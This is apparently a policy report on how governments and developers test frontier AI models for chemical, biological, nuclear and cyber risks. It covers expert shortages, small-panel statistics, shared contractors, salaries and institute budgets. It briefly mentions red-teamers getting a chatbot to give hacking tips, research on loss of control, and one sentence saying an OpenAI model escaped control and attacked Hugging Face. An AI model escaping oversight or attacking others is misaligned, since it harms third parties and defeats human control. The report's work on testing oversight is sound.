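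- Nuclear results are the hardest. The NNSA could tell an ally that a model had crossed some threshold, but most allies could not see the questions or check the grading.

A nuclear warning of that kind would still be useful, because an ally can tighten security at its own sites without knowing which design problem a model solved. The ally would have to trust the American judgement, much as it trusts other intelligence it cannot verify.

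Larger agreements could make access more dependable. The German Marshall Fund proposes a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over export controls on AI, and notes that the EU and the United States have already committed to seek mutual recognition in cybersecurity. Mutual recognition would let each side accept the other's tests, so developers would not have to repeat them. This will be hard while the American tests are classified, because the European Commission would have to accept a result without seeing the tasks or the pass mark.

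RUSI wants governments and developers to agree on published standards for who gets access, when and on what terms. The most useful terms for testers would be a minimum number of days with each model before release and a version without the filters that hide biological and cyber abilities. The Five Eyes communiqué contains neither. Even a binding agreement would probably let the US government suspend access in an emergency, but requiring it to give reasons and restore access by a set date would make a repeat of September less likely.

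## The shortage of specialists qualified to test for weapons and cyber risks

A government that gets a new model before launch still needs people who can tell whether the model's answers would work, and very few people can do that for chemical weapons. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 for its September 2026 release, it reported ratings from three chemists, and one of them disagreed completely with the other two.

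### What a tester has to know

A doctorate in biology is not enough to qualify someone to test AI models for biological weapons risks, because far fewer biologists have studied a virus as a weapon than can grow one. OpenAI used scientists with more than a year of laboratory experience to answer its questions about faulty protocols. For questions about making biological weapons, it worked with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience of dangerous pathogens from national security work.

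The gap between general training and weapons experience is wider in chemistry. Universities and drug companies train thousands of people in synthesis, but the Chemical Weapons Convention tightly restricts work with nerve agents, so most people with practical experience of them have worked in government defence laboratories.

Hacking is easier to learn legally, because anyone can practise on deliberately flawed systems. Xander Davies, who leads a red team at UK AISI, is 25. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a 2026 *New York Times* article republished by The Star, reports that his team needed about six hours to get OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips.

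Testers also have to be good at using models. According to Anthropic, getting the most scientific help out of a model is difficult and error-prone, even for researchers with a lot of practice. A chemist who asks poor questions may miss dangerous capabilities that a more skilled user would have found.

Government work also requires security clearance. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, a job advertisement that closed on 6 September 2026, requires two levels of British vetting. The first normally requires five years' residence in the country and the second around ten. The institute sponsors people who have no clearance yet, but a virologist who moved to Britain three years ago would struggle to qualify.

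Testers should also be free of financial ties to the companies they test, but few people would find it easy to sell a stake that might rise sharply in value. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded the institute and chairs it, had invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. Anthropic's value has since risen from about $4 billion to as much as $900 billion.

These requirements can quickly shrink the pool of candidates. As an invented example, suppose 2,000 people in a country know enough about dangerous pathogens to test for weapons risks. If 20% of them are skilled with AI models, 400 remain. If 30% of those can get a clearance, 120 remain. If half of those have no tie to a developer, 60 remain. If 10% of those want the job, the institute has six candidates.

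The number of qualified specialists may be even smaller, because the requirements conflict. People from defence laboratories often have security clearances but have had less chance to use the newest models, while the people who know the models best have often worked for the companies that make them.

An employer can reduce the shortage by building a team of people with different skills. UK AISI's chemical and biological team includes virologists, bacteriologists, engineers and behavioural scientists, so the institute sought machine learning and computational biology skills for the September post and treated virology as a bonus. Each team member must still meet the requirements on clearances and conflicts of interest.

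### How many people made the published judgements

| Model | Task | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini | Choosing between a model's answer and an expert's | 46 biology experts |
| o3-mini | Answering protocol questions, for comparison with the model | 19 scientists with doctorates |
| o3-mini | Using the model for a week on questions about biological threats | 7 biology experts |
| Mythos 5.1 | Developing and rating chemical weapons scenarios with the model | 3 chemists |
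| Mythos 5.1 | Planning crop protection with the model | 5 biologists |

The largest group, OpenAI's 46 evaluators, had the simplest job. They judged which of two answers to a question was more accurate, easier to understand and easier to carry out in a laboratory. They made thousands of these comparisons across nine versions of OpenAI's models. On all three measures, answers from the version of o3-mini without safeguards beat the human answers, which OpenAI had picked from the best available. But the comparisons reflect the opinions of only 46 people, who could prefer an answer that would fail in the laboratory.

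OpenAI got a firmer result from the 19 scientists, whose median score on the protocol questions was 42%, compared with 23% at best for o3-mini. A baseline like this uses scarce specialists efficiently because a developer can compare every later model with the same scores.

The seven experts who probed o3-mini came closest to testing what a skilled attacker could do. All seven found the model significantly more useful than the internet alone, and four mentioned faster searching and information they would not have found online. OpenAI had ten people probe the model for nuclear and radiological risks, so a domain that gets little testing overall does not always have the fewest experts.

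Mythos 5.1 exceeded the level Anthropic treats as notable on both long virology tasks, the Virology Capabilities Test and both of Dyno Therapeutics' tests. It fell short only on DNA screening, a test Anthropic plans to retire. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on experts who had used the model to conclude that it was below the threshold for novel weapons. They reported that it rarely had original ideas, went along with bad plans, and sometimes misrepresented what a scientific paper had found.

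The experts had used an earlier version without safeguards, which Anthropic suspects was somewhat weaker in these respects than the final model. Anthropic says this modestly reduces its confidence.

### What three chemists can establish

Two of the three chemists gave the model the equivalent of a 3 on Anthropic's uplift scale of 0 to 4, and the third gave it a 0.

The median of these scores is 3 and the mean is 2, so the choice of average changes the result by a whole level. If the three chemists were a random sample of those qualified, the usual 95% interval for the mean would run from −2.3 to 6.3, wider than the scale. The share of qualified chemists who would give the model a 3 or more could be anywhere from 9% to 99%.

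The disagreement has several possible causes. Each expert rated a scenario they had developed with the model, so the third chemist may have picked a topic the model handles poorly. The chemist may also have marked more strictly, been worse at asking questions, or received one of the refusals that even this version occasionally gave.

Anthropic could separate some of these causes without finding another chemist by having each of the three chemists grade all three conversations. If they all gave the third conversation a 0, the model probably failed at that topic or was asked poor questions. If only the third chemist gave it a 0, and also gave the other conversations low marks, the difference came from how that chemist grades.

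A small panel of specialists is better at finding a danger than at ruling one out. If one chemist gets a workable new idea from the model, that is evidence of a danger, and other specialists can check it. But a panel that finds nothing may have lacked the specialist who would have found the danger.

This matters for the threshold on novel weapons, which corresponds to a score of 4, the level of a world-leading expert. Anthropic notes that no expert has yet given the model a 4. The table shows how reassuring that is for panels of different sizes, again assuming random samples. The middle column is for the case where one expert in five would give the model a 4.

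| Panel size | Chance that the panel includes none of them | Largest share of such experts still plausible if nobody gives a 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 51% | 63% |
| 7 | 21% | 35% |
| 19 | 1% | 15% |
| 46 | Under 0.1% | 6% |

With a panel of only three chemists, the absence of a 4 is very weak evidence. A larger panel helps only if its members can recognise a rare insight. World-leading specialists are best able to do that, and there are by definition very few of them.

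Comparisons between models are more reliable than the scores themselves, because a strict marker is strict with both models and the bias largely cancels out. The two chemists who gave high ratings considered Mythos 5.1 equal to Mythos 5, and the biologists who had tested both models rated the new one the same or lower. Anthropic therefore has fairly good evidence that Mythos 5.1 was not a big advance on Mythos 5, but much weaker evidence about how dangerous either model is.

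### The outside review and what Anthropic did next

The outside reviewers who agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably fell short of the threshold thought that fewer than ten experts might have taken part in the human tests, and they wanted Anthropic to recruit more. They also suspected that the model had too little computing power on the RNA test, and estimated that the human participants had two to ten times its resources. More computing power might raise the automated score, but it would not settle the disagreement among the chemists.

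To address the lack of outside checks on chemical and biological weapons risks, they wanted, at a minimum, an assessor from outside Anthropic to see all the unpublished evidence, ask follow-up questions and publish a judgement.

Anthropic already had a similar arrangement for automated AI research. METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days, along with scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. It ran only a few tests of its own. For an earlier assessment, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February *Risk Report*. A chemist or biologist could do similar work from documents and interviews, without a laboratory.

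Anthropic also supports outside testing in principle. In its proposals to governments that June, it said the law should require frontier developers to engage external evaluators, among other duties (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic does not appear to have answered the reviewers publicly, but its next releases partly addressed their concerns. Outside evaluators including METR and Frontier Design, which had already run the crop exercise for Mythos 5.1, tested Claude Opus 5.5 before launch, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), published three weeks after Mythos 5.1 came out. Anthropic says external testing supported its conclusion on AI research, but its summary mentions no external testing for its conclusion on weapons.

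The exercises grew. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.2, released in November, from two exercises with 16 participants each, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths. This partly meets the request for more experts but not the request for an outside judgement, because Anthropic still decides what the results mean. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.2, its agreement again covered only AI research.

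### The same few contractors

An independent assessor for biology would be hard to find, because the obvious candidates already work for the developers. SecureBio helped make all three automated tests that Anthropic used on Mythos 5.1 for known biological weapons, and Dyno helped with both automated tests for novel ones. Six of OpenAI's ten chemical and biological evaluations of o3-mini drew on questions or experts from Gryphon or SecureBio.

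| Organisation | Work for Anthropic | Work for OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SecureBio | Long virology tasks, Virology Capabilities Test, DNA screening test | 350 virology questions |
| Deloitte and Gryphon Scientific | Long virology tasks, grading of trials | Questions on biological threats and practical laboratory knowledge |
| Gray Swan | Automated attacks on Claude Fable 5.1's safeguards | Public contest to get past o3-mini's safeguards |

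The second row lists one business under two names because Deloitte bought Gryphon in 2024. Tests may also spread between developers. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists a virus-shell assembly test that has almost the same name as the one Dyno runs for Anthropic.

Even research on testing methods relies on these specialists. Signature Science helped write Anthropic's long virology tasks and sells uplift studies. It reports that its head of AI biosafety was also one of the 16 practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed (Signature Science, 2026).

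Shared blind spots seem a more serious problem than commercial pressure. If SecureBio's specialists overlook a step that matters to an attacker, Anthropic's tests and OpenAI's will both omit it, so a reassuring result from one developer would not independently confirm the other's. People usually worry instead that a contractor that reports bad news may not get the next contract. There is no public sign that any of these organisations has softened a result, and a contractor with several clients can more easily risk annoying one of them.

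Sharing tests also has a benefit, because outsiders can compare developers' models if they all run the Virology Capabilities Test in the same way. One remedy would therefore be to share the tests but have different people judge the results. For example, SecureBio could keep writing questions, while specialists who had no part in writing them decided whether a model was safe to launch.

Working without payment makes an evaluator only a little more independent. METR worked unpaid under its agreement with Anthropic on Mythos 5.1 and wrote the first draft of the summary, but Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the final text. METR also depends on Anthropic for access to the next model.

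Contractors have the most freedom when they can test models without anyone's permission. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) covers public models from ten developers and uses 542 prompts written by experts with doctorates. SecureBio repeats the test because the same model can respond differently to the same prompt on different days. The test measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests, but not how much it could help if it complied.

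OpenAI has recently found new sources of outside expertise for its testing. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes how OpenAI used 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked GPT-6.2 to predict which hypotheses the results supported. Sequitur Research separately tested how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out. Using the academics' results is a clever way to draw on scarce experts, because a scientist who hands over an unpublished result needs no clearance or skill with AI, and the model can't have seen the answer in training. Twenty-one results is a small set, but many more laboratories could contribute.

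### Expert baselines for cyber tests

Cyber testing needs specialists more for writing tasks and showing how long a person takes to do them than for judging results. For o3-mini, OpenAI's in-house cybersecurity expert decided which puzzles were hard enough to count.

Nobody seems to publish vacancy figures for this work, so the main evidence of the shortage is the work testers have not done. For example, UK AISI has not yet timed experts on most of its short hacking tasks, and its 20-hour figure for the 32-step simulated attack is only an estimate.

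Longer tasks will make this harder. Even with only one expert per task, a set of 70 week-long tasks would require 2,800 hours of expert work, about a year and a half for one person. At an assumed $150 an hour, that would cost $420,000, more than the $300,000 in computing needed to run one model on the same set. Testers could reuse the experts' times for later models, but one person's time on a task is a poor guide to how long others would take. Using three experts per task would raise the cost to nearly $1.3 million.

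### Pay and recruitment

The AI Security Institute advertised its September post at £65,000 to £145,000 a year. The top figure, about $195,000, is the limit for everyone at the institute except senior leaders, according to The Star. A pension contribution of almost 29% applies only to basic salary, which is capped at £74,605, so it adds at most about £21,600.

How low the institute's salaries look depends on what else a candidate could earn. *The Star* reports that many staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies. The outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 put pay for Anthropic's researchers who apply machine learning to biology at $150 to $250 an hour, or roughly $300,000 to $500,000 a year, which is 1.5 to 2.6 times the institute's maximum. But a university virologist in Britain a few years past a doctorate might earn £40,000 to £50,000, so even the institute's lowest salary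 would be a considerable raise.

Low pay should therefore make it harder to hire people who know AI than people who know viruses. The September post called for someone who knows both, so the institute has to compete directly with the developers for candidates. Raising ten salaries from the maximum to $400,000 would cost about $2 million a year, roughly the cost of Active Site's laboratory trial. Civil service pay rules may be a bigger obstacle than the cost.

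Some evidence suggests that more specialists become available when there is money to hire them. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, report that SecureBio's AI team tripled its headcount in 2025, adding people in virology, machine learning, software and policy. That growth would have been difficult if the supply of specialists were fixed. But the team is still small, and some of the new staff may have come from other testing organisations, in which case the total number of specialists hardly changed.

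UK AISI attracts people with benefits other than money, such as early access to models and influence on government decisions. Some staff treat the work as a "tour of duty", a phrase quoted in *The Star*. Short stays bring in people who would never accept a permanent pay cut, but they create a conflict of interest that is harder to remove than Hogarth's. Someone can sell shares before starting the job, but a tester who plans to return to industry in two years can't know which of the tested companies will hire them next.

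Secondments, in which an employer lends a specialist for a fixed period, suit the rarest skills best. A chemist from a defence laboratory may already have a clearance and has no reason to please an AI company. A one-year secondment works much less well for someone who needs vetting first. If British vetting took 243 days, as a Top Secret clearance does for American contractors, two-thirds of the year would pass before the work began. Specialists seconded from AI developers would bring useful knowledge of models, but they should not test their own employer's products.

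Fellowships could increase the number of qualified testers rather than just redistribute them. Anthropic used its STEM Fellows, a group of in-house scientists, as red-teamers for the first time on Mythos 5.1. The fellows received instructions similar to the experts' and tried to design a new or enhanced agent. The experts rated their own scenarios as largely feasible, whereas reviewers rated the fellows' plans as only marginally feasible because of gaps in the protocols and practical planning. Scientific experience was not enough to get the most dangerous help from the model, though the fellows may improve with practice. They also work for the developer, so training them adds no independent testers.

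### Whether generalists with AI can replace specialists

Generalists with a model's help did nearly as well as specialists in the crop exercise. The two specialist teams scored slightly higher on average, but the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure and got the highest score for innovation. The specialists' advantage was in details, such as noticing that several of the resistance genes acted on connected pathways and could interfere with one another, which the model had not mentioned.

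The results of the larger exercises for Mythos 5.2 favoured specialists slightly more, since a team with bacteriophage experts wrote the highest-rated report. But no report, including that one, scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

These results support using generalists as participants. Testing what a moderately skilled attacker could do with a model requires moderately skilled people, who are far more common than specialists. Using a leading virologist in that role would waste their time.

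Judging the results also takes expertise. Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them into their plans. The errors included quantities wrong by a factor of ten and doses that turned out to be guesses. A generalist grader would miss many of these and could overrate a plan that would fail, or mark down an unfamiliar one that would work. Graders also estimated how long the work would have taken without the model, which only someone who has done similar research can do. The estimate was 15 working days for the Mythos 5.2 exercises, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

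A model can do some of the grading if a specialist sets the standard. OpenAI used o1-preview to mark answers to the questions it had written with Gryphon, and adjusted the grader and the marking rules until its marks matched those of a trusted biosecurity expert. This applies one specialist's judgement to far more answers than they could read, but it repeats their mistakes across all of them. A second expert would find many of those mistakes by marking a random sample of the same answers without seeing the first marks, which would cost a few days' pay.

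## Budgets and staffing of government AI testing institutes

Testing institutes have to fund higher pay for specialists from their budgets, which vary widely. Britain gives UK AISI about £60 million a year. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, gave CAISI about $15 million in 2026.

### What the institutes have to spend

| Body | Money | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK AISI | £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million a year, before an extra £120 million announced in October 2026 | Testing, other research and at least some grants |
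| CAISI | About $15 million in fiscal 2026 | Testing, standards and work with industry |
| EU AI Office | €9.08 million in testing contracts, put out to tender in 2025 | Outside help with tests, but not the office's own staff |
| Canada's institute | C$50 million over five years, from 2024 | Safety research, much of it through partner organisations |
| Singapore's institute | S$50 million for the Digital Trust Centre, which became the institute in 2024 | Research on trustworthy technology in general |
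| Australia's institute | A$29.9 million, announced in December 2025 | Setting up the institute and its work |

The last three rows show the sums governments announced at or before each institute's launch, and later budgets may have changed them. Canada's sum averages C$10 million a year, or roughly US$7 million, which is less than half of CAISI's funding.

Staff numbers are even harder to compare. UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff by mid-2026, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT (2026). The European Commission planned for more than 140 people when it set up the AI Office in 2024, but the office enforces and explains the whole AI Act, and testing models is only part of that work. Canada's institute works largely through a research charity and the National Research Council, and Singapore's is based at a university, so both draw on people employed by other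 organisations.

CAISI probably has around 30 staff. Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many, so if UK AISI has about 100, CAISI has no more than about 33.

### Reconciling the British figures

Most published figures for UK AISI's budget are consistent with each other. In its October 2025 spending plans, DSIT (2025) gave the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. Those four years total £240 million, the figure Civil Service World's *Spending Review* had reported in June. Including 2025/26, the five-year total is £306 million. The AI Security Institute's website lists its funding as £66 million per financial year, which matches only 2025/26.

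The Star published a figure of £360 million without saying what period it covered. The figure probably includes earlier spending. If the institute spent £54 million between its launch in November 2023 and March 2025, the total up to 2030 would be £360 million. The £240 million plus the extra £120 million from October 2026 also equals £360 million, but this is probably a coincidence because the article appeared in May.

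DSIT described the £60 million a year as enough to maintain current operations. That is 9% less than the institute had in 2025/26, and it does not rise with prices. If prices rose by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 would be worth £56.5 million in 2026/27 prices.

The extra money should more than reverse that decline. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes an additional £120 million for the institute's testing, research and technical standards. If the institute received it evenly over the three years from 2027/28, its budget would rise to £100 million a year.

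Salaries for technical staff take up a small part of the British institute's budget. If 100 people all earned its normal maximum of £145,000, their pay would come to £14.5 million, less than a quarter of the £60 million budget. Pensions and taxes would add to that, but a large share must still go on other staff, contracts, computing and grants. The institute says it can mobilise more than £15 million in grants, though partners may provide some of that. It also has priority access to national computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, which it shares with other researchers and probably doesn't pay for from its own budget. Its advantage over CAISI may therefore be greater than the difference between their budgets.

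In July 2026 a new government under Andy Burnham disbanded DSIT, the department behind the 2025 plans, and moved its work to a larger business and science department, Computer Weekly reported. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, which he compared to three generations of frontier models. The October announcement suggests that at least the institute's funding survived the change.

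### CAISI's funding and its 2027 request

For fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, Congress set aside at least $55 million for AI work at NIST, CAISI's parent agency. This included up to $10 million for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the centre had also received $10 million in each of the previous two years.

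IFP's $15 million figure for CAISI adds half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which the centre could spend over fiscal 2025 and 2026, to the $10 million from Congress. Both the $10 million and $15 million figures are correct, and comparisons with Britain vary depending on which is used. Transformer's estimate that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding fits £66 million (about $88 million) against $15 million. The £60 million budget (about $80 million) is eight times the $10 million from Congress alone.

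The Trump administration asked Congress for an increase from $11 million to $28 million for fiscal 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials. IFP puts the request at $27 million, made up of the same $11 million base and a $16 million expansion. The $1 million difference is perhaps due to rounding or a late revision. NIST's own figure is the better one to use.

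The same request would cut the rest of NIST's laboratory research. Gates and Szakal show funding for laboratory programmes falling from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. Excluding CAISI's share, the cut is about 16%. Congress had already cut the research budget by $13.25 million the year before, according to their March presentation. The administration was willing to give CAISI more money while cutting the rest of the agency, which is fairly strong evidence that it valued the centre's work. It prepared the request before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out, so it was not responding to their hacking abilities.

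### What the Institute for Progress thinks CAISI needs

IFP used the tasks in the administration's AI Action Plan to estimate that a limited centre would cost $26 million and a fully equipped one $84 million. It interviewed people at leading testing organisations and compared its staffing figures with those of similar bodies, including UK AISI. It then divided the work of the fully equipped centre into four parts.

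| Workstream | Yearly cost | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | Hiring researchers, running hackathons |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million | Tests for weapons risks, hidden backdoors and resistance to attack |
| Monitoring AI and running tests | $13.7 million | Testing new American and foreign models, studying AI use abroad |
| Sharing findings and coordinating | $10.2 million | International standards, work with companies |

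These add up to $52 million. The remaining $32 million pays for leadership, support staff, overheads, contractors and computing.

IFP assumes that each employee costs about $350,000 a year. This is $195,200, the top salary on the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and other costs. IFP uses the same figure for all staff, and acknowledges that it is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. It adds 10% to these staff costs for further overheads, then adds 10% of the resulting total for contracts and grants and 8% of it for computing.

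The table uses those shares to estimate what six different budgets would buy. The first two are CAISI's actual funding without and with the loan, and $20 million is the amount in a bill before Congress.

| Yearly budget | Employees | Contracts and grants | Computing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 million | 22 | $0.8 million | $0.7 million |
| $15 million | 33 | $1.3 million | $1.0 million |
| $20 million | 44 | $1.7 million | $1.4 million |
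| $26 million (limited) | 57 | $2.2 million | $1.8 million |
| $28 million (2027 request) | 62 | $2.4 million | $1.9 million |
| $84 million (full) | 185 | $7.1 million | $5.7 million |

At $15 million, the method gives 33 employees, close to the number implied by Transformer's comparison with Britain, so the assumptions seem reasonable.

The limited version would have $2.2 million for contracts. A wet-lab trial like Active Site's, at $1.9 million, would leave about $0.3 million for all other outside specialists, question sets and practice networks that year. The full version could pay for two such trials and have $3.3 million left. At its 2026 funding, the centre could not pay for one from its contracts budget. To fund one, it would have to hire fewer people or share the cost with others, as the funders of Active Site's trial did.

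Computing looks less restrictive for now. Thirty runs on practice networks with an expensive model cost about $13,000, which even a $10 million centre could afford many times a year. But a set of 70 week-long hacking tasks might cost $300,000 per model. At that price, the full version could test about 19 models a year, while the limited version could test only about six and would have nothing left for other domains.

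### What the limited version leaves out

The limited centre would still run its core tests for cyber and CBRN risks, so most of what it gives up is other work. By IFP's account, it would not have the capacity to:

- work with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, or run hackathons;
- help write AI incidents into industry standards for responding to emergencies;
- protect developers' AI secrets from theft before an attack happens.

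It would also do little to influence what intelligence agencies collect on foreign AI, or to help set up a planned centre where companies would share warnings about AI-enabled attacks. It would meet with industry and other outside groups twice a year. A shortage of money would therefore reduce the work of getting test results acted on, as well as making the tests shallower.

The plan can include weapons tests partly because other agencies would help build them. IFP expects CAISI to develop tests on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons with the departments of Homeland Security and Energy, so it would need fewer staff of its own. That makes sense, since the Energy Department already has people with the right clearances. But the $84 million does not include the cost of their time, so the full cost to the government would be higher.

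IFP may also underestimate how often tests need replacing. Several biology and cyber tests have already become too easy for the best models, but IFP expects a test to run for many years before it needs major updates, so that engineers could later move from writing tests to running them. If CAISI had to keep rewriting its tests, the $24.6 million for developing them would be a permanent cost, and the institute would have to hire more people to run them.

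IFP argues that $84 million is modest because the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to testing as Britain does. This comparison depends heavily on what counts as the government's budget. Britain spends £66 million on testing out of total public spending of roughly £1.35 trillion. The same share of total US federal spending, which is roughly $7 trillion, would be about $340 million. That is still four times IFP's full estimate, so $84 million is modest by either calculation.

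### Whether richer institutes cover more risks

If resources decide coverage, UK AISI should test more domains than CAISI, and its published work suggests that it does. Its research areas include cyber misuse, the control of AI systems that may not behave as intended, models' ability to copy themselves, and AI's influence on people's views, and it also has a chemical and biological team. Its website features a comparison of open-weight models' hacking abilities and a large-scale experimental study of AI persuasion, published in *Science*. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of closely tracked risks, so the British institute had the money and freedom to study a risk that a leading developer had given a lower priority.

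CAISI's published work is narrower, covering cyber and biological abilities, a chemistry test that Scale developed with the centre, and weaknesses in Chinese models. The administration has told the centre to stop publishing its reports on models, so its published work shows less of what it tests than published work does in Britain.

A lack of money does not explain the difference well. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's research on aligning models with human intentions, so CAISI has some of the expertise needed to study loss of control. Gates and Szakal say the extra $17 million would pay for work on cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, Chinese models and the state of AI progress, but they do not list loss of control or manipulation. With more money, CAISI would probably do more work in the domains it already covers, at least at first.

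Nuclear weapons are the clearest case in which a larger budget has not led to wider coverage. UK AISI has several times CAISI's budget but does not list nuclear or radiological weapons among its research areas. The NNSA has done much more on nuclear risks from AI, although testing AI is a tiny part of its work.

Institutes with smaller budgets can also do more when they share the work. Singapore's institute has far less money than Britain's, but it helped lead the joint exercise on AI agents in which Kenya wrote tasks.

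### How the EU divides its testing money

The European Commission's contracts show more directly how a government divides money between risks. In 2025 it invited bids for €9.08 million of technical help with AI safety, divided into six lots. Four match the risks in the EU's code of practice: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The fifth covers wider social harms, and the sixth is for a software platform for testing AI agents.

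Each lot has its own contract, which guarantees some work on every risk. A contractor with an easy way to test hacking can't use the money set aside for testing manipulation. In a single institute, a team that is better at winning resources might take that money. But separate contracts also mean the Commission can't easily move money when one risk grows much faster than the others.

The sums are also small. An equal split would give each lot about €1.5 million, slightly less than one large wet-lab trial costs. The CBRN contractor would have to cover four kinds of weapon with its share, and could not fund such a trial even if it did nothing else. The money also would not buy access to nuclear weapons secrets. The contractors would probably cover many risks, but mostly through risk analysis, automated tests and small expert panels.

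The domains on this list follow the code of practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act. The Commission therefore chose which risks to test based on legal duties rather than cost, but the budget limits how deeply contractors can study each one.

### Ministers' mandates

Comparing an institute before and after its mandate changes is a better check than comparing countries, because an institute can change direction while its budget stays much the same.

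In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would also set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office to study problems such as fraud and child sexual abuse. These changes did not require a larger budget.

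The institute continued to work on loss of control after it was renamed. In a letter to Parliament about the renamed institute, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, cited a warning that risks could come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The institute later tested whether models behave as intended.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and, according to IFP, directed it more towards national security and foreign AI. He told CAISI to lead unclassified tests and to focus on demonstrable risks, naming cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He did not list nuclear weapons, and much of the work of testing AI for nuclear risks would be classified anyway.

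Congress gave the centre $10 million both before and after this change, and the domains in the 2027 budget request are almost the same as those Lutnick named. The centre's best-known publications in late 2024 were joint tests with UK AISI of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but since the renaming they have been reports on DeepSeek's models.

Two other changes complicate this comparison. The loan from the modernisation fund raised the centre's total resources somewhat, and DeepSeek's models became much more capable in early 2025, which gave the centre a stronger reason to test them. But the mandate explains the shift from American to Chinese models better than the budget does, because a modest increase in funding gives a centre no reason to make that shift.

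Evidence of risk can in turn shape mandates. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains the transcript of a parliamentary hearing on 30 November. The prime minister, Burnham, quoted a letter he had received the day before, in which UK AISI warned, with considerable uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. He then set out four principles, which began with human control of AI at every level and included checks by independent experts, possibly inside the developers. He also said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

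In this case the testers and the minister influenced each other. An institute with enough money to study loss of control can supply the evidence that makes it a political priority. Institutes will rarely discover that a domain deserves more attention if they don't study it, so an early decision to leave one out can last a long time.

The priorities in the October spending package differed from those in the prime minister's speech. The package's largest sum for AI security was £165 million for biosecurity. Another £130 million was for cyber defence, divided between a "National Cyber Shield" and a centre for finding weaknesses in important computer systems, and £120 million was for UK AISI. Loss of control had no separate sum, though UK AISI can spend part of its increase on it.

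Most of the biosecurity money will not fund tests of AI models. A new laboratory will receive £100 million of it to detect and monitor biological threats using AI, and the other £65 million will go towards surveillance and medicines. The laboratory could still help UK AISI by bringing together biologists and AI researchers, the combination of skills that testers find hardest to recruit. But it will also receive up to £200 million in credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so if its staff ever judged whether those models were dangerous, they would be assessing companies that supply a large part of their resources.

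UK AISI could also take on too much. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) want it to help British testing companies become trusted suppliers. They say this would need a political decision to widen its mandate. They consider its technical staff its most important asset and warn against overstretching them, but think that putting less emphasis on testing before release would free some capacity. That would be a bad trade for the coverage of AI risks, because private companies can learn to check ordinary business software, while very few organisations can test a frontier model for weapons risks before its launch.

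The evidence suggests that ministers and laws mostly determine which domains an institute is meant to test, while its budget affects how many tests it can run and how demanding they are. Testing AI for nuclear risks is a partial exception, because neither a wider mandate nor more money would give a civilian institute access to the classified information it would need.

### American funding bills

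Congress had not settled CAISI's 2027 funding by early December 2026. Federal programmes usually need both an authorisation law, which sets out what an agency should do and how much Congress may give it, and an appropriation, which provides the money.

The main authorisation bill, H.R. 9363 from Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, would establish CAISI in law and authorise $20 million a year. The House science committee approved it on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), and FedScoop reports that the vote was unanimous. S. 3952, a Senate bill on voluntary AI standards, also has a section on CAISI.

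At a hearing in July, Obernolte said CAISI needs close to $100 million a year, about five times what his bill provides. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that the centre could use more resources and said that people with the right expertise could easily earn more in the private sector. In the same week, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

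Accounts differ on why the bill stayed at $20 million. FedScoop reports that Obernolte offered an amendment for $100 million and withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Transformer's sources said that a House rule prevented members from formally introducing amounts above the appropriations committee's $20 million ceiling. Both may be right, since committee members sometimes raise an amendment they know can't pass to put their view on record. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the higher amount.

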